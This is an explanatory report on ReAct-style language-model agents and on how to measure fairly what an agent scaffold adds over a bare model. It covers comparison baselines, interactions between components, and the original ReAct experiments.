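# Does a ReAct-Style Agent Framework Improve a Language Model's Performance on Professional Tasks, and How Can the Gain Be Measured Fairly?

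## Language models, agents and the reasoning-and-acting loop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a method for running such a model in a loop inside a program. The model writes out its reasoning and an action to take, such as a search; the program carries out the action and returns the result; and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. Researchers at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in 2022, and most of what people now call AI agents run on some version of it. Companies sell such agents for legal research, financial analysis and other professional work. Anyone deciding whether to use one would want to know how much the program improves on the same model's reply to a plain question, and which part of the program is responsible.

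That comparison needs a name for the model on its own. Papers about agents often call it the "base model", and this report also uses that phrase for the model underneath the agent, whatever training it has had. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means a model that has had only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Both senses fit PaLM-540B, the Google model used in the paper that introduced the method, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), because it had little training beyond pretraining. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" in the broader sense, for models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers had trained extensively to follow instructions and use tools. The less ambiguous term is *bare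 model*, which means the language model underneath an agent, in a single call with no tools and no loop.

### A single call and its limits

A call to a language model works like a mathematical function. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $f(p) \rightarrow a$, where the model $f$ turns a prompt $p$ into an answer $a$. The model's parameters do not change between calls, so it retains nothing from earlier prompts. Chat products make it appear to remember by sending the earlier conversation with each new message.

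A language model can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its *context window*, the maximum length of text it can process, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions, documents, earlier messages and the question all share this space. Developers have made context windows much longer, but in the standard design the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and a model may use a long text less well than a short one. A bare model can therefore produce a good deal about contract law in general, but nothing reliable about a particular contract that isn't in the prompt.

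Some techniques improve a bare model's answers without giving it new information about the question. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the answer, but when the example included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only examples, so extra length alone did not explain the gain.

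*Self-consistency* adds a vote. The method samples several chains of thought from the same model for the same question and takes the most common final answer. If $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, it returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is simply the answer with the highest count, and discards the reasoning. The bet is that sound reasoning tends to converge while errors scatter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question and raised PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The catch for professional work is that a vote needs answers that can match. Forty samples may well agree on a revenue figure, but no two drafts of a legal memo will be identical, and voting on memos would require some further test of whether two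 of them agree.

### Tool calls and scaffolds

A language model needs tools to retrieve a document that has never been in its prompt, because more sampling will not fetch it. A *tool call* is a request, in the model's output, for an operation outside the model, such as searching a database, running code or placing an order. The model only produces the request and, in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code or the model company's servers perform the operation, and the result goes into the next prompt.

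The program that does this is the *scaffold*, or *harness*. It writes the prompts, describes the available tools, runs the calls, manages the model's context, and determines when to stop. Sources define the terms differently. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who measured how such programs affect benchmark scores and costs, use scaffold, harness and wrapper interchangeably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves "harness" for the component that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that gives the model access to particular tools and services. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes a third usage, in which developers assemble the scaffold beforehand and the harness executes it, but adds that the two phases overlap in practice. Because of that overlap, this report treats the two words as synonyms.

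Gundlach and colleagues list majority voting among the things a scaffold may manage. An agent's score can therefore include some effect of self-consistency, and anyone comparing it with a single answer from the bare model has to check whether it does.

### The loop, step by step

A *ReAct-style agent* is a model in a scaffold that repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting through a tool and observing the result until it answers. Yao and colleagues described the cycle formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of permitted actions. The choice depends on the context,

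$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is everything that has happened so far, in order, beginning with the question. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action in that context. In a ReAct-style agent the language model serves as the policy, which suits it well, since a language model is already a device for assigning probabilities to continuations of a text.

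So far this describes an agent that acts without reasoning. Yao and colleagues' addition was to enlarge the action set from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$ is a *thought*. It changes nothing in the outside world, no observation comes back, and the context grows by the thought alone:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

A tool action does bring something back, so the context grows by the action and its result:

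$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

A thought has an effect only because it stays in the context and changes the probabilities of the text that follows. In a thought, the model may break the question into parts, extract the relevant figure from a long result, or note that a search failed and propose another.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. In the 2022 experiments on questions about Wikipedia, finishing was itself an action. The agent could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or call "finish" with an answer. The scaffold also capped each run, at seven steps for one set of questions and five for another. Many current scaffolds have no separate "finish" action. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the convention they follow: a response with no tool call ends the task. With the thought and the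 tool call together in one output, the whole loop is this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + question
repeat at most T times:
    output  = model(context)        # reasoning, then tool call or answer
    context = context + output
    if output has no tool call:
        return the answer in output
    result  = run(the tool call)
    context = context + result
return "no answer within T steps"
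```

For example, a language model might be asked what revenue Halden Instruments, a fictional maker of laboratory equipment, earned in the fourth quarter of its 2025 financial year. The scaffold gives the model three tools, one to search company filings, one to open a section of a filing, and one to do arithmetic.

1. The model writes that it needs the fourth-quarter report, and calls the search tool with the company's name and the period. The result lists reports for the first three quarters and an annual report, but nothing for the fourth quarter.
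2. With that list in the context, the model writes that the annual figure minus the first nine months should give the missing quarter. It opens the income statement in the annual report. The result shows revenue of 812.4 million dollars for the year.
3. The model opens the third-quarter report. The result has two columns, 204.9 million for the three months and 596.1 million for the nine months, and the model notes that the second is the one to subtract.
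4. The model sends 812.4 − 596.1 to the calculator and gets 216.3. Its next output contains no tool call, only the answer of 216.3 million dollars, and the loop stops.

The full record of such a run (reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer) is its *trajectory*. If the model had picked the wrong column in step 3, it would have answered 607.5 million. A grader could tell from that answer that the agent had failed, but would need the trajectory to see that it had searched and planned well and then misread a table.

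### What has changed since 2022

The original version of ReAct used only plain text. Yao and colleagues wrote example trajectories by hand, six for one set of questions and three for the other, and put them in the prompt. The model imitated their format, including the numbered labels for thoughts and actions, and the scaffold had to extract the tool's name and argument from the text. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models worked similarly. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* instructed developers to set a stop sequence, a string that halts generation, so that the model would stop after writing a call and continue only once it had the real result.

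Models now return the request as structured data. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input that conforms to a schema supplied by the developer; the scaffold uses the identifier to match each result to its call. OpenAI added a similar feature to its models in 2023, and the developer Willison, in *function calling*, described it as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models fine-tuned to execute it. Sources use the term "ReAct" differently. Ríos-García and colleagues test "ReAct" and "structured tool-calling" as two different scaffolds, while *SkVM* (2026) describes LLM agents in general as working in a ReAct loop. "ReAct-style" covers both scaffolds, because they share the same cycle and differ only in the format of the request.

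Developers have also moved the reasoning into the model. In 2022, models wrote out thoughts by following examples in the prompt, whereas current models are trained to write their reasoning. Anthropic's documentation now describes manual control over the number of reasoning tokens as a legacy feature, and newer models use "adaptive thinking", in which the amount of reasoning varies with the task. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe planning, tool use and error recovery moving into the model in the same way. They expect this to change how work is divided between the model and the harness, but they still expect the harness to be needed to provide access to the environment, store the state of the work and enforce limits.

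Reasoning models change the agent and also the bare model it is compared with. In 2022, a model answered a question directly unless it was prompted to produce a chain of thought. In 2026, a reasoning model usually produces one when given a hard question, so the bare model already does the reasoning half of ReAct.

Because so much happens inside the model, the loop around it can be small. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 clinical tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors and set in an electronic health record system. Its scaffold is about 300 lines of Python and offers 14 tools, 13 for reading and writing the health record and one for saving files. At each turn the model receives the instruction and the complete history so far, and the run ends when a response contains no tool call or after 100 steps. Much of the remaining code passes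 tool errors back to the model as messages, cuts any result longer than 10,000 characters and adds a hint on how to narrow the query, and aborts a run if the same call returns the same result five times in a row. Liu and colleagues avoided ready-made agent kits so that differences in score would reflect the models and not the scaffolding.

These tasks need 27 tool calls on average, far more than the seven steps allowed in 2022, and the scaffold logs every trajectory. In one trajectory, an agent managing a patient with adrenal insufficiency wrote an urgent cardiology referral into its plan but never placed the order, an omission that a grader who saw only the written plan would have missed.

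Longer runs fill up the context, which was hardly a problem in the early ones. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the context's length after each tool result and, if it has passed a set limit, compacts the context before calling the model again. From that point $c_t$ is an edited version of the history, so any test of the agent also measures how well the history was edited.

### Pipelines, one-pass retrieval and multi-agent designs

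The defining feature of the loop is that a result can change the next step. Guo and colleagues use this property to distinguish agents from single calls, static retrieval systems and fixed scripts, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same distinction. Many systems that give a model tools and documents are not agents in this sense.

A *fixed pipeline* is a sequence of model and tool calls that a developer sets in advance and that the model cannot change in response to results. For the Halden question, it might search for the quarter's report, open the income statement and have the model extract the revenue. This would work for the first three quarters. For the fourth, the search finds no report, and the pipeline either halts or extracts a number from the wrong document. A developer who knew how companies file their accounts could add a branch for fourth quarters, and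 the pipeline would then get the answer with fewer calls and less room for error than the agent. The loop is therefore most useful in situations that nobody foresaw, which are much more common in some kinds of professional work than in others.

One-pass retrieval, the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, is a short fixed pipeline. The program searches a collection once, typically with the user's question as the query, places the best-matching passages in the prompt and calls the model once. If the passages include both the annual and the nine-month figures, the model can do the subtraction without a loop, but if they include only the annual figure, there is no second search to find the other. One-pass retrieval matters for measurement because it gives the model outside information without a loop, whereas a comparison between an agent and a bare model changes both at once.

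Multi-agent designs run several models, or several copies of one model, in different roles. Guo and colleagues list arrangements in which one plans, another executes and a third verifies, as well as debates, committees and routing to specialists. Each agent may run its own ReAct-style loop. The line between single-agent and multi-agent designs is not sharp. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* includes ordinary tools for starting and stopping sub-agents, so a run that begins with one loop can end with several. When that happens, a higher score than the bare model's may come from the extra models, the extra calls or one model checking another's work, as well as from the loop.

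## What "uplift" means and what an agent adds to a model

*Uplift* is the difference in average score between an agent and a stated *comparison condition*, with the same model on the same tasks. If a test has $n$ tasks, and $s_i(A)$ and $s_i(C)$ are the scores of the agent $A$ and the comparison condition $C$ on task $i$, then

$$U(A, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s_i(A) - s_i(C)\bigr].$$

If an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the comparison condition answers 45 correctly, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The uplift is the same whether the agent answers 15 questions correctly that the comparison condition missed and loses none, or answers 35 such questions correctly but misses 20 that the comparison condition got right.

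The definition holds the model fixed because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model, $\beta_h$ the effect of the harness, and $\gamma_{mh}$ an interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to that pairing. If the same model moves from harness $h'$ to harness $h$, the first two terms cancel and the change is $(\beta_h - \beta_{h'}) + (\gamma_{mh} - \gamma_{mh'})$. The first bracket is the same for every model and the second is not. The algebra also works if $h'$ is no harness at all, so an uplift measured on one model carries over to another only as far as the interaction is small.

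The choice of $C$ can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds with a general-purpose scaffold that already had tools, and they remark that many of the same scaffolds "would look comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tool calls. A claim that an agent adds 20 points is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

### Which comparison fits which question

A law firm deciding whether to buy an agent should compare it with whatever the firm would otherwise use, such as a chat product, a fixed pipeline or a cheaper agent. For this decision, it doesn't matter why the agent performs better. If it performs better only because the vendor licensed a good database of case law, the firm still benefits, provided it couldn't have connected the same database to something cheaper.

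A researcher who wants to know whether the loop itself causes the gain needs a much stricter comparison, ideally one where only the loop differs. Both conditions need the same documents and tools, similar amounts of computation, and prompts refined with equal effort.

A poor scaffold can hide how capable a model is at its best. Starace (2026) argues in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do, so a low score from one scaffold is weak evidence of a limit. Measuring a model's best performance therefore depends on *elicitation*, the effort spent on prompts, tools and settings to bring it out. To find maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result, while to predict performance in deployment they recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use.

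Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same published score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the agent they might deploy. Only the last reading is well defined without further work, because the score comes from testing that agent.

### From "the agent scored higher" to "the framework improved the model"

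The usual inference from an agent's score has several premises, most of which go unstated:

1. The agent and the bare model used the same model, with the same settings, on the same tasks.
2. The agent's average score was higher, by more than chance would produce.
3. A higher score means better work.
4. The model did that work, and not fixed code in the scaffold.
5. The two conditions differed only in the framework's loop.

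Therefore, the loop made the model do better work.

The agent loop does not change the model's parameters, so any gain is in the performance of the model and scaffold together.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* and found that premises 3 and 4 both failed. The task was to collect trade records from a simulated data service that returned faults, duplicates and irrelevant rows. The benchmark was supposed to test decisions about retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the result, but the scaffold handled all three. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer checked the format of a submission and the submitter's own description of it, so an invented set of records earned the same 0.987 out of 1 as the correct set. When the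 researchers left the decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

Few professional benchmarks can depend so little on whether answers are correct, but this extreme case gives a usable rule. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the set of decisions that a benchmark is claimed to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. A score supports a claim about the model only if $D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$. Otherwise, the tester can either return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

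Most comparisons between an agent and a bare model violate Premise 5 in several ways at once.

### Rival explanations for a gain

The most obvious explanation for an agent's gain, other than the loop itself, is extra information. An agent that can open Halden Instruments' annual report will beat a bare model that has never seen it, but so might the bare model with the report pasted into its prompt. Specialised tools are a separate explanation, since a calculator or a chemistry program may add no facts about the case and still do a step that the model does unreliably. The gain then comes from the tool, which a fixed pipeline could also call.

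Agents also use more computation. A run calls the model many times, and the model processes the growing context again on each call, while the bare model gets one attempt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Fail* that a high score may partly reflect this additional computation, or a workflow that the harness's developers designed for the task. A vote over many answers from the bare model would show how much of the gain additional computation can produce without a loop.

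Prompts and tuning can raise a score as much as an architecture can. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on Gemini 1.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. A few prompting techniques, such as having the model restate the relevant code before fixing it, raised the system's score from 9% to 32%. If a developer spends months on the agent's prompts and an afternoon on the baseline's, the measured uplift includes the effect of that extra work.

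Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used a placebo to isolate the effect of one kind of prompting. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop. Some received a prewritten plan, while others received shuffled words from the shop's policy, matched to the plan in length and packaging. The real plan raised success by 7.17 percentage points over the placebo, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The placebo did not detectably lower success compared with no guidance. Both groups ran in a loop, so someone comparing the agents that had the plan with a bare model would have wrongly attributed the plan's gain to the loop.

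The last rival is an answer format that suits the scorer. When a missing or unreadable answer scores zero,

$$\text{average score} = \text{share of tasks answered} \times \text{average score on those answered}.$$

Suppose two systems are each right on 70% of the questions they answer, but one gives a readable answer 90% of the time and the other 60%. They score 63% and 42% overall, and the 21-point gap comes entirely from how often they give a readable answer. Wang, Zhao and Ding found a similar pattern when they ran five models in five harnesses on clinical calculations and on questions about long patient histories. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that every harness had answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

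A hospital would rightly prefer a system that delivers an answer to one that doesn't. But delivering an answer is different from reasoning better, and sometimes a clearer instruction about the output format would also achieve it.

### A ladder of comparison conditions

One way to separate these explanations is to test the same model under conditions that add the ingredients one at a time. The table below shows invented scores from a fictional company's test of an agent on 100 questions about company accounts. The agent and the fixed pipeline have the same tools, which let them search for filings and open them.

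| Condition | What it brings in | Score (%) | Agent's uplift over it (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | The question alone | 14 | +54 |
| Reasoned answer | A chain of thought | 20 | +48 |
| Vote over 15 reasoned answers | More computation | 24 | +44 |
| One-pass retrieval | Outside information from one search | 47 | +21 |
| Full-context single call | All the relevant documents, with no searching | 74 | −6 |
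| Fixed pipeline | Tools, used in a set order | 68 | 0 |
| ReAct-style agent | A loop, so that results can change the next step | 68 | n/a |

The company could truthfully advertise a gain of 54 points. But an analyst who always has the right filings would do better with a single full-context call, because the agent sometimes fails to find a document that the analyst could have supplied. A firm that has thousands of filings and doesn't know which ones matter can't use the full-context call, and for that firm the pipeline is the alternative that comes close to the agent.

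The agent's tie with the pipeline could hide a difference between them. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions concern fourth quarters, as the Halden question did. The agent gets 16 of these right and the pipeline 4, while on the other 80 questions the agent gets 52 right and the pipeline 64, so both total 68. If fourth quarters made up half of the test and each system stayed as accurate on each kind of question, the agent would score 72.5% and the pipeline 50%. The uplift would rise from zero to 22.5 points although neither system had changed, so uplift depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the comparison condition.

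The steps of the ladder do not strictly build on one another. One-pass retrieval leaves out the vote, and the pipeline has to find documents that the full-context call is given. A strict version would keep every earlier addition at each step, for instance by voting over several full-context answers. With current reasoning models, the direct answer and the reasoned answer may also be the same condition, unless the provider lets the tester switch the reasoning off.

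Researchers have built ladders of this kind, but often without the lowest levels. In *AI Harness Engineering*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) propose four levels for software agents, starting with the task and the code, then adding tools, project memory and verification. The model, task and starting state stay fixed. They tried the ladder on only one validation task, so it is mainly a proposed design. *Harness Annealing* (2026) defines a level at which the model gets only the question, but leaves it out of the main comparison, where even the lowest level can search and read the code. A comparison that starts there can rank the parts of a harness, but it can't measure how much they add to a bare model. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) includes a full-context call alongside two kinds of agent working on patient records.

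### Why the differences need not add up

The successive changes in the invented table are +6, +4, +23, +27, −6 and 0, which sum to 54. A different order of rungs could give quite different changes, so these don't reliably measure each ingredient's share of the gain. They sum to the total only because the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in any chain of differences.

The trouble is that ingredients interact. Suppose that on the same questions the fictional company tries search and the loop separately. A reasoned answer with neither scores 20%, and one search without a loop scores 47%. A loop without search, in which the model can only revise its own answer, scores 22%. With both, the score is 68%. The interaction is the part of the joint gain that the separate gains leave unexplained:

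$$68 - 47 - 22 + 20 = 19 \text{ points}.$$

The loop adds 2 points without search and 21 with it, while search adds 27 points without the loop and 46 with it, so there is no single correct figure for the loop's contribution. One convention, the Shapley value, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, which assigns 11.5 points to the loop and 36.5 to search. This is a fair way to divide the total gain, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the loop when search is present (a loss of 21 points) or of adding it to a model without search (a gain of 2).

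Ingredients can also overlap, so that their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that good planning may prevent the errors that a later check would have caught. In their shop experiment, a final check alone reduced the share of wrong results that passed as complete by 48.4 points. Combining planning and checking reduced it by 49.8 points, at about twelve times the added cost. Planning added little on this measure, though it did increase the number of tasks done correctly.

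### Hard cases for the definition

Some tasks are impossible for a bare model. It can write that a patient needs an urgent referral, but it can't place the order in a health record. The model therefore scores zero by construction, and the agent's uplift equals the agent's own score. That uplift figure is accurate and may be relevant to a buyer, but it can't show that the agent's loop was necessary. A fixed pipeline with permission to place orders, or a single model call whose written orders a program carries out, would be a more informative comparison.

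It is also easy to misjudge which tasks fall into this class. A model can fix many bugs in a large codebase without an agent's loop, even though the work seems suited to an agent that can search the files, edit them and run tests. Jiang and colleagues put as much of the code as would fit into the prompt, up to two million tokens, and had the model write the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 38% this way, against 32% in a carefully tuned agent scaffold, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50.8%. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as free of scaffolding and tools, but it sampled eight fixes for each problem and chose among them with tests and a vote. When the code was too long, an earlier call ranked the files. These steps make it a fixed pipeline on the ladder above. The result is good evidence that these problems don't require a loop, and weaker evidence that one call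 is enough.

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on 100 problems from the same set. GPT-5-nano, a small model, solved 31% as an agent but none in a single call, even though the 64,000-token prompt included every file that the correct fix required. Many of its answers had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. Jiang and colleagues had asked for the old code and its replacement, a format that needs no line numbers, so some of the difference between the two results may come from the answer format and some from the models. A full-context call can fail for reasons that have little to do with not having a loop.

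Another problem is that a single request to a supposedly "bare" model may already contain a small ReAct-style run. OpenAI's developer guide explains that once a developer has enabled web search, the model chooses whether to use it. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* lists prices for "GPT‑4o search" and a smaller search model. OpenAI's *Web Search and States with Responses API* (2025) describes an interface that can take several steps within one request, using tools on the company's own servers. Open Responses, a common specification for such interfaces, also provides for tools that the model's provider runs.

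If a tester mistakes a run that used the provider's tools for a direct answer, the measured uplift will usually be too small, because the comparison condition already has some of what the agent adds. Whether a model counts as bare therefore has to depend on what happens behind the interface. A tester can enforce this by switching off the provider's tools and checking the response for any record of their use. For a buying decision, the search-enabled product may well be the right comparison, as long as the test report describes it as search-enabled.

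Labels can mislead in the other direction too. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) tested a system called Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. It reports 91% accuracy for Cognitive Core, 55% for "ReAct" and 45% for Plan-and-Solve, a method that writes a plan and then follows it. (The case-by-case results show one more error for each system, which would make the scores 9, 5 and 4 out of 11.) According to an appendix, "ReAct" was one call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the case and all three source documents in the prompt. It had no tools, observations or loop, so its score doesn't show how a ReAct agent would perform. On the ladder, it was a full-context single call, and Plan-and-Solve, which made two calls in a set order, was a short fixed pipeline.

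Seck openly defends this choice as what a practitioner without a specialised framework would deploy, which makes it a reasonable comparison for a buyer. It doesn't show how Cognitive Core compares with a ReAct-style agent. Cognitive Core is much closer to such an agent than the baseline was, since it retrieves sources and chooses its next step based on what it has found. Labelled accurately, the experiment gives some support for loops, because a system with a loop beat a single full-context call by four cases. That support is limited because Seck chose the cases to expose failures that Cognitive Core was designed to prevent, and because the runs with published timings took between five and eleven minutes, compared with a minute or less for the single call.

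## What the original ReAct experiments showed

The 2022 ReAct paper contains an early version of this ladder. Yao and colleagues ran one model, PaLM-540B, on the same questions under several conditions. They made the prompts for every condition from the same hand-written examples, so no condition had better-chosen examples than another. A full example contained thoughts, actions and observations. Removing the actions and observations left a chain-of-thought prompt, removing the thoughts left a prompt for an agent that acts without written reasoning, and removing all three left only questions and answers.

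Two of the tests were about facts. HotpotQA has questions whose answers depend on two or more Wikipedia articles, and FEVER has claims for which the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports them, refutes them or doesn't settle them. The model received only the question or claim. Its Wikipedia tool was deliberately weak and found articles mostly by their exact names, so the model had to reason about what to look up next.

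Yao and colleagues also tried two hybrids. One took the most common answer from 21 chains of thought, but switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the chains gave that answer. The other started with ReAct and switched to the chain-of-thought method if the agent ran out of steps.

| Condition | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
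| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then vote if there is no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone scored 2 points lower than chain-of-thought prompting and 1.3 points lower than direct answering. On FEVER, it scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought, but only half a point higher than a majority vote over 21 chain-of-thought answers to each question. Yao and colleagues explain the better result on FEVER by noting that a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail, so looking it up matters more.

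Four of the conditions cover every combination of thoughts and tools, so their interaction can be calculated as in the fictional company's test. On FEVER, tools added 1.8 points without thoughts and 4.6 with them, an interaction of 2.8 points. On HotpotQA, tools lowered the score by 3.0 points without thoughts and by 2.0 with them. Thoughts improved the effect of tools on both benchmarks, as the theory behind ReAct predicts.

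These differences are small enough that some could be due to chance. In an appendix experiment, ReAct with PaLM-540B scored 29.4% on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions. That is 2 points above its score in the main table and equal to the chain-of-thought score there. A score of that size on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

The 2022 scores are now outdated, but the experiments' design and the account of how the two methods failed are still useful. Systems trained specifically for HotpotQA already reached 67.5% that year. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), GPT-5.6 answers roughly 85–90% of HotpotQA questions correctly with evidence in the prompt, and Qwen3-8B, which has about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as PaLM, answers 73–79% correctly.

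### How the two methods failed

Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and 0% of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. In the remaining 28–29% of each method's failures, the answer was right but didn't exactly match the stored answer.

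Both methods failed on a little over 70% of all questions, so multiplying these figures by that rate gives shares of the whole test. Hallucination caused chain of thought to fail on about 40% of questions, and ReAct avoided these failures. But ReAct's failure rate from reasoning errors was about 23 percentage points higher than chain of thought's, and failed searches added about 17 points, which almost exactly cancels the gain. With only 50 failures per method, each of these estimates could be off by about 10 points.

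This suggests that the benefit came from the retrieved information and that the loop had a drawback. In a frequent error, the agent got stuck repeating its previous thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, partly caused this. They also thought that the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation made the model's reasoning less flexible. A one-pass retrieval condition would have helped to separate the effect of the information from that of the loop, but the experiment didn't include one.

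Despite the zero for hallucination, ReAct did sometimes invent facts or reasoning. In this sample, 6% of its correct answers came from trajectories containing such inventions, compared with 14% for chain of thought. An agent can therefore also reach the right answer by luck.

Exact matching also understated the accuracy of both methods. If 28–29% of the failures were really correct answers, it lowered each method's score by about 20 points, ten times the difference between the two scores. Some reference answers were out of date. One question asked about the size of a hotel that had since grown, and ReAct got no credit even though it was the only method to find the current figure.

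### The household game and the online shop

The larger gains came in two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent types commands like "open microwave 1" to do household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a customer's description.

ReAct beat agents trained with imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, according to the paper's abstract. BUTLER, the ALFWorld baseline, learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task and completed 37% of the games, while ReAct with its best prompt completed 71%. That is impressive for a method that needed two examples per task type, but the comparison is between different models, so the difference isn't an uplift in the sense defined earlier.

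The prompted baseline was an acting-only agent, which used PaLM-540B and the same examples without the thoughts. Its best prompt completed 45% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 71% for ReAct's best, a gain of 26 points. Each figure comes from the best of six prompts, chosen by their scores on the test itself. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and its worst scored 48%. Yao and colleagues reported an average relative gain of 62% from adding thoughts, which implies an average of about 35% for acting only and a gain of about 22 points. They also gave GPT-3 the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, and it completed 78.4% of the same games, so the prompts' success was not specific to PaLM.

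On WebShop, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions and the acting-only agent on 30.1%. Even the acting-only agent matched the systems trained with imitation learning (29.1%) and with imitation plus reinforcement learning (28.7%). Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

The acting-only agent also ran in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next command. The gains of 26 and 10 points therefore measure what written reasoning adds to an agent that already has tools and a loop. They don't measure what the whole framework adds to a bare model, which would score zero because of how the tasks are set up.

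Yao and colleagues also tested a version in which they rewrote the examples so that the thoughts contained only a breakdown of the current goal and the current subgoal, with no reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best score on ALFWorld fell from 71% to 53%, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered a great deal.

### The reversal after fine-tuning

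Smaller models were worse at learning ReAct from a prompt. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, behind direct answers, chain of thought and acting only. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models for each method, using 3,000 trajectories that the method had generated and that had ended in correct answers. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

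The explanation in *ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* is that training a model on questions and answers mostly teaches it to memorise facts, some of them false, while training it on searches teaches it how to find facts, a skill that carries over to new questions.

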